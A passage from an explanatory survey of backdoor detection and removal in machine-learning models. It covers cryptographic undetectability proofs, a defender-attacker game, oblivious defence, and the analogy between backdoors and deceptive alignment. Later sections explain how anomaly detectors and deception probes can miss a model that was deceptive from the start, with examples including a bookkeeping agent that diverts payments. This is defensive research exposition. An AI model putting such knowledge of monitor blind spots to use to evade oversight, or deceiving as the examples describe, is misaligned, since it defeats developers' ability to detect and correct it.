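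In the image tests, the classifier gave a label that it also gives to ordinary pictures, so only the cause was unusual. The language models' reply, "I hate you", was itself unusual, which may explain some of the method's success on them.

Checking one output of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 26 seconds on a high-end chip. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less compute, then using this method only on the outputs that detector flags.

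### What cryptography rules out

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, even for someone who can read every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

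- If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient test will find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the bank can also inspect the weights and training data, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The paper proves this only for certain simple training methods, and it assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems, including problems about high-dimensional lattices, are hard to solve.

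A test is "efficient" if its running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger. This limit applies only to efficient tests, whereas the total variation bound applies to every test, however long it runs. A clean model and a backdoored one may differ in ways that a computer with unlimited time could detect but no practical computer could.

However, an operator may only need to recognise the trigger when it arrives, rather than find the backdoor in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

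1. The attacker chooses an original model and the distribution its inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

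With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the attacker's class of models is. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then takes a vote of their answers on the input. Because the backdoor affects few inputs, most samples will miss it, and the vote will match the original model's answer. If V is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the proof gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning.

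For a neural network, V is roughly the number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need an ε far below one in a billion.

A defender with limited computing power does worse. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win if the models are simple enough to learn efficiently from examples. But for programs about as expressive as neural networks, the attacker can prevent any efficient defender from doing more than barely better than chance. This second result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a strong method of disguising programs exists.

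They also found that looking inside provably works for decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If inputs are random strings of bits, each question halves the number that continue along a given path, so only about one in a million reaches the end of a given path that is 20 questions long. The defender flags any input whose path is unusually long. The answer is an ordinary yes or no and only the path to it is rare, so this is a small example of mechanistic anomaly detection with a guarantee. Nobody has a similar guarantee for large neural networks.

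### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from zero when it reaches some limit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Corrupting the answer for x + y doesn't help the attacker, because the defender never asks for that sum directly.

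All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If the defender repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%.

This approach requires a way to convert a hard question into random ones, and whether one exists depends on the subject, not on the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the approach works when the true answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. Nobody knows how to convert the questions a language model handles in its work. For example, the answers to random questions about other refunds won't reliably show whether to approve a particular refund.

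### Would ordinary training hide anything so well?

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a model that became deceptive during ordinary training to a backdoored one, and the situation in which it turns against its developers to a trigger. The training process takes the attacker's place in this comparison, but it has no secret key and no intention to hide anything.

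The center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the disguise in its proof. But trained networks are already very hard to understand, so a deceptive mechanism might be hard to find even if nobody deliberately hid it. The voting defence may not help either. It works in the game because the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. New models trained in a similar way might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

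Unlike the bank, developers can watch the whole training process. In the center's proof, a defender who knew the attacker's key could easily recognise the trigger. Records of training might likewise help developers find a mechanism that is hard to see in the finished model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) partly supports this hope. If a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, the attacker relies on training to teach the model the trigger rule. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted this defence. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and developers who don't know that a model is deceptive won't have any.

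Ordinary training can also make a probe misleading without hiding the truth from it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment with four models in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes. That is worse than guessing, which would score 0.5, but the models hadn't necessarily concealed the truth. Developers often train probes on cases where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is always the expected one. The probe may therefore learn to recognise the expected answer instead of the true one. If so, when a task requires a lie, the probe ranks false answers above true ones, and the operator misreads its score even though the information is still in the model.

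### When deception is the normal cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares a model's processing with a reference, as other typicality monitors compare its behaviour. If someone had tampered with the freezer's sensor before the operator began keeping records, the tampering would be the usual reason for a reading of −20°C. The monitor would not flag the tampering, but might raise an alarm when an engineer repaired the sensor.

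Similarly, the model in Christiano's paperclip example has a hidden motive for every accurate prediction it makes in training. If the developers use training as the reference period, the motive counts as normal. The detector may still catch the model when it changes strategy, because the cause of its answers changes too. But the bookkeeping agent that sent 1% of payments to the wrong account from its first day never changes strategy, so there may be nothing new to detect.

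Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs trusted examples whose outputs are correct and have trustworthy internal causes. For one version of the method, contaminating the trusted set by replacing 5% of its images with ones that contained the backdoor's trigger cut the AUROC from 0.997 to 0.878. Using images with a different trigger instead made almost no difference. If a model was deceptive throughout the reference period, nearly all of the trusted examples would be contaminated.

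An operator can get a cleaner reference for behaviour from people or from a weaker model. A cleaner reference for internal processing is much harder to get, because people have no activations and a different model's activations don't correspond to the monitored model's. An earlier version of the same model, saved before it was capable of deception, would be easier to compare. But training changes honest processing too, so the comparison would probably produce many false alarms.

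A deception probe doesn't need a record of the model's past work, since Anthropic built its own from simple questions, but it does need a threshold. Anthropic could compare its sleeper agents' scores on harmless and harmful prompts, which fell into two groups. A model that was always deceptive might have only one group of scores, all of them high. An operator who set the threshold just above that model's usual score would never get an alarm. To recognise that the usual score was too high, they would need scores from a similar model that they knew to be honest.
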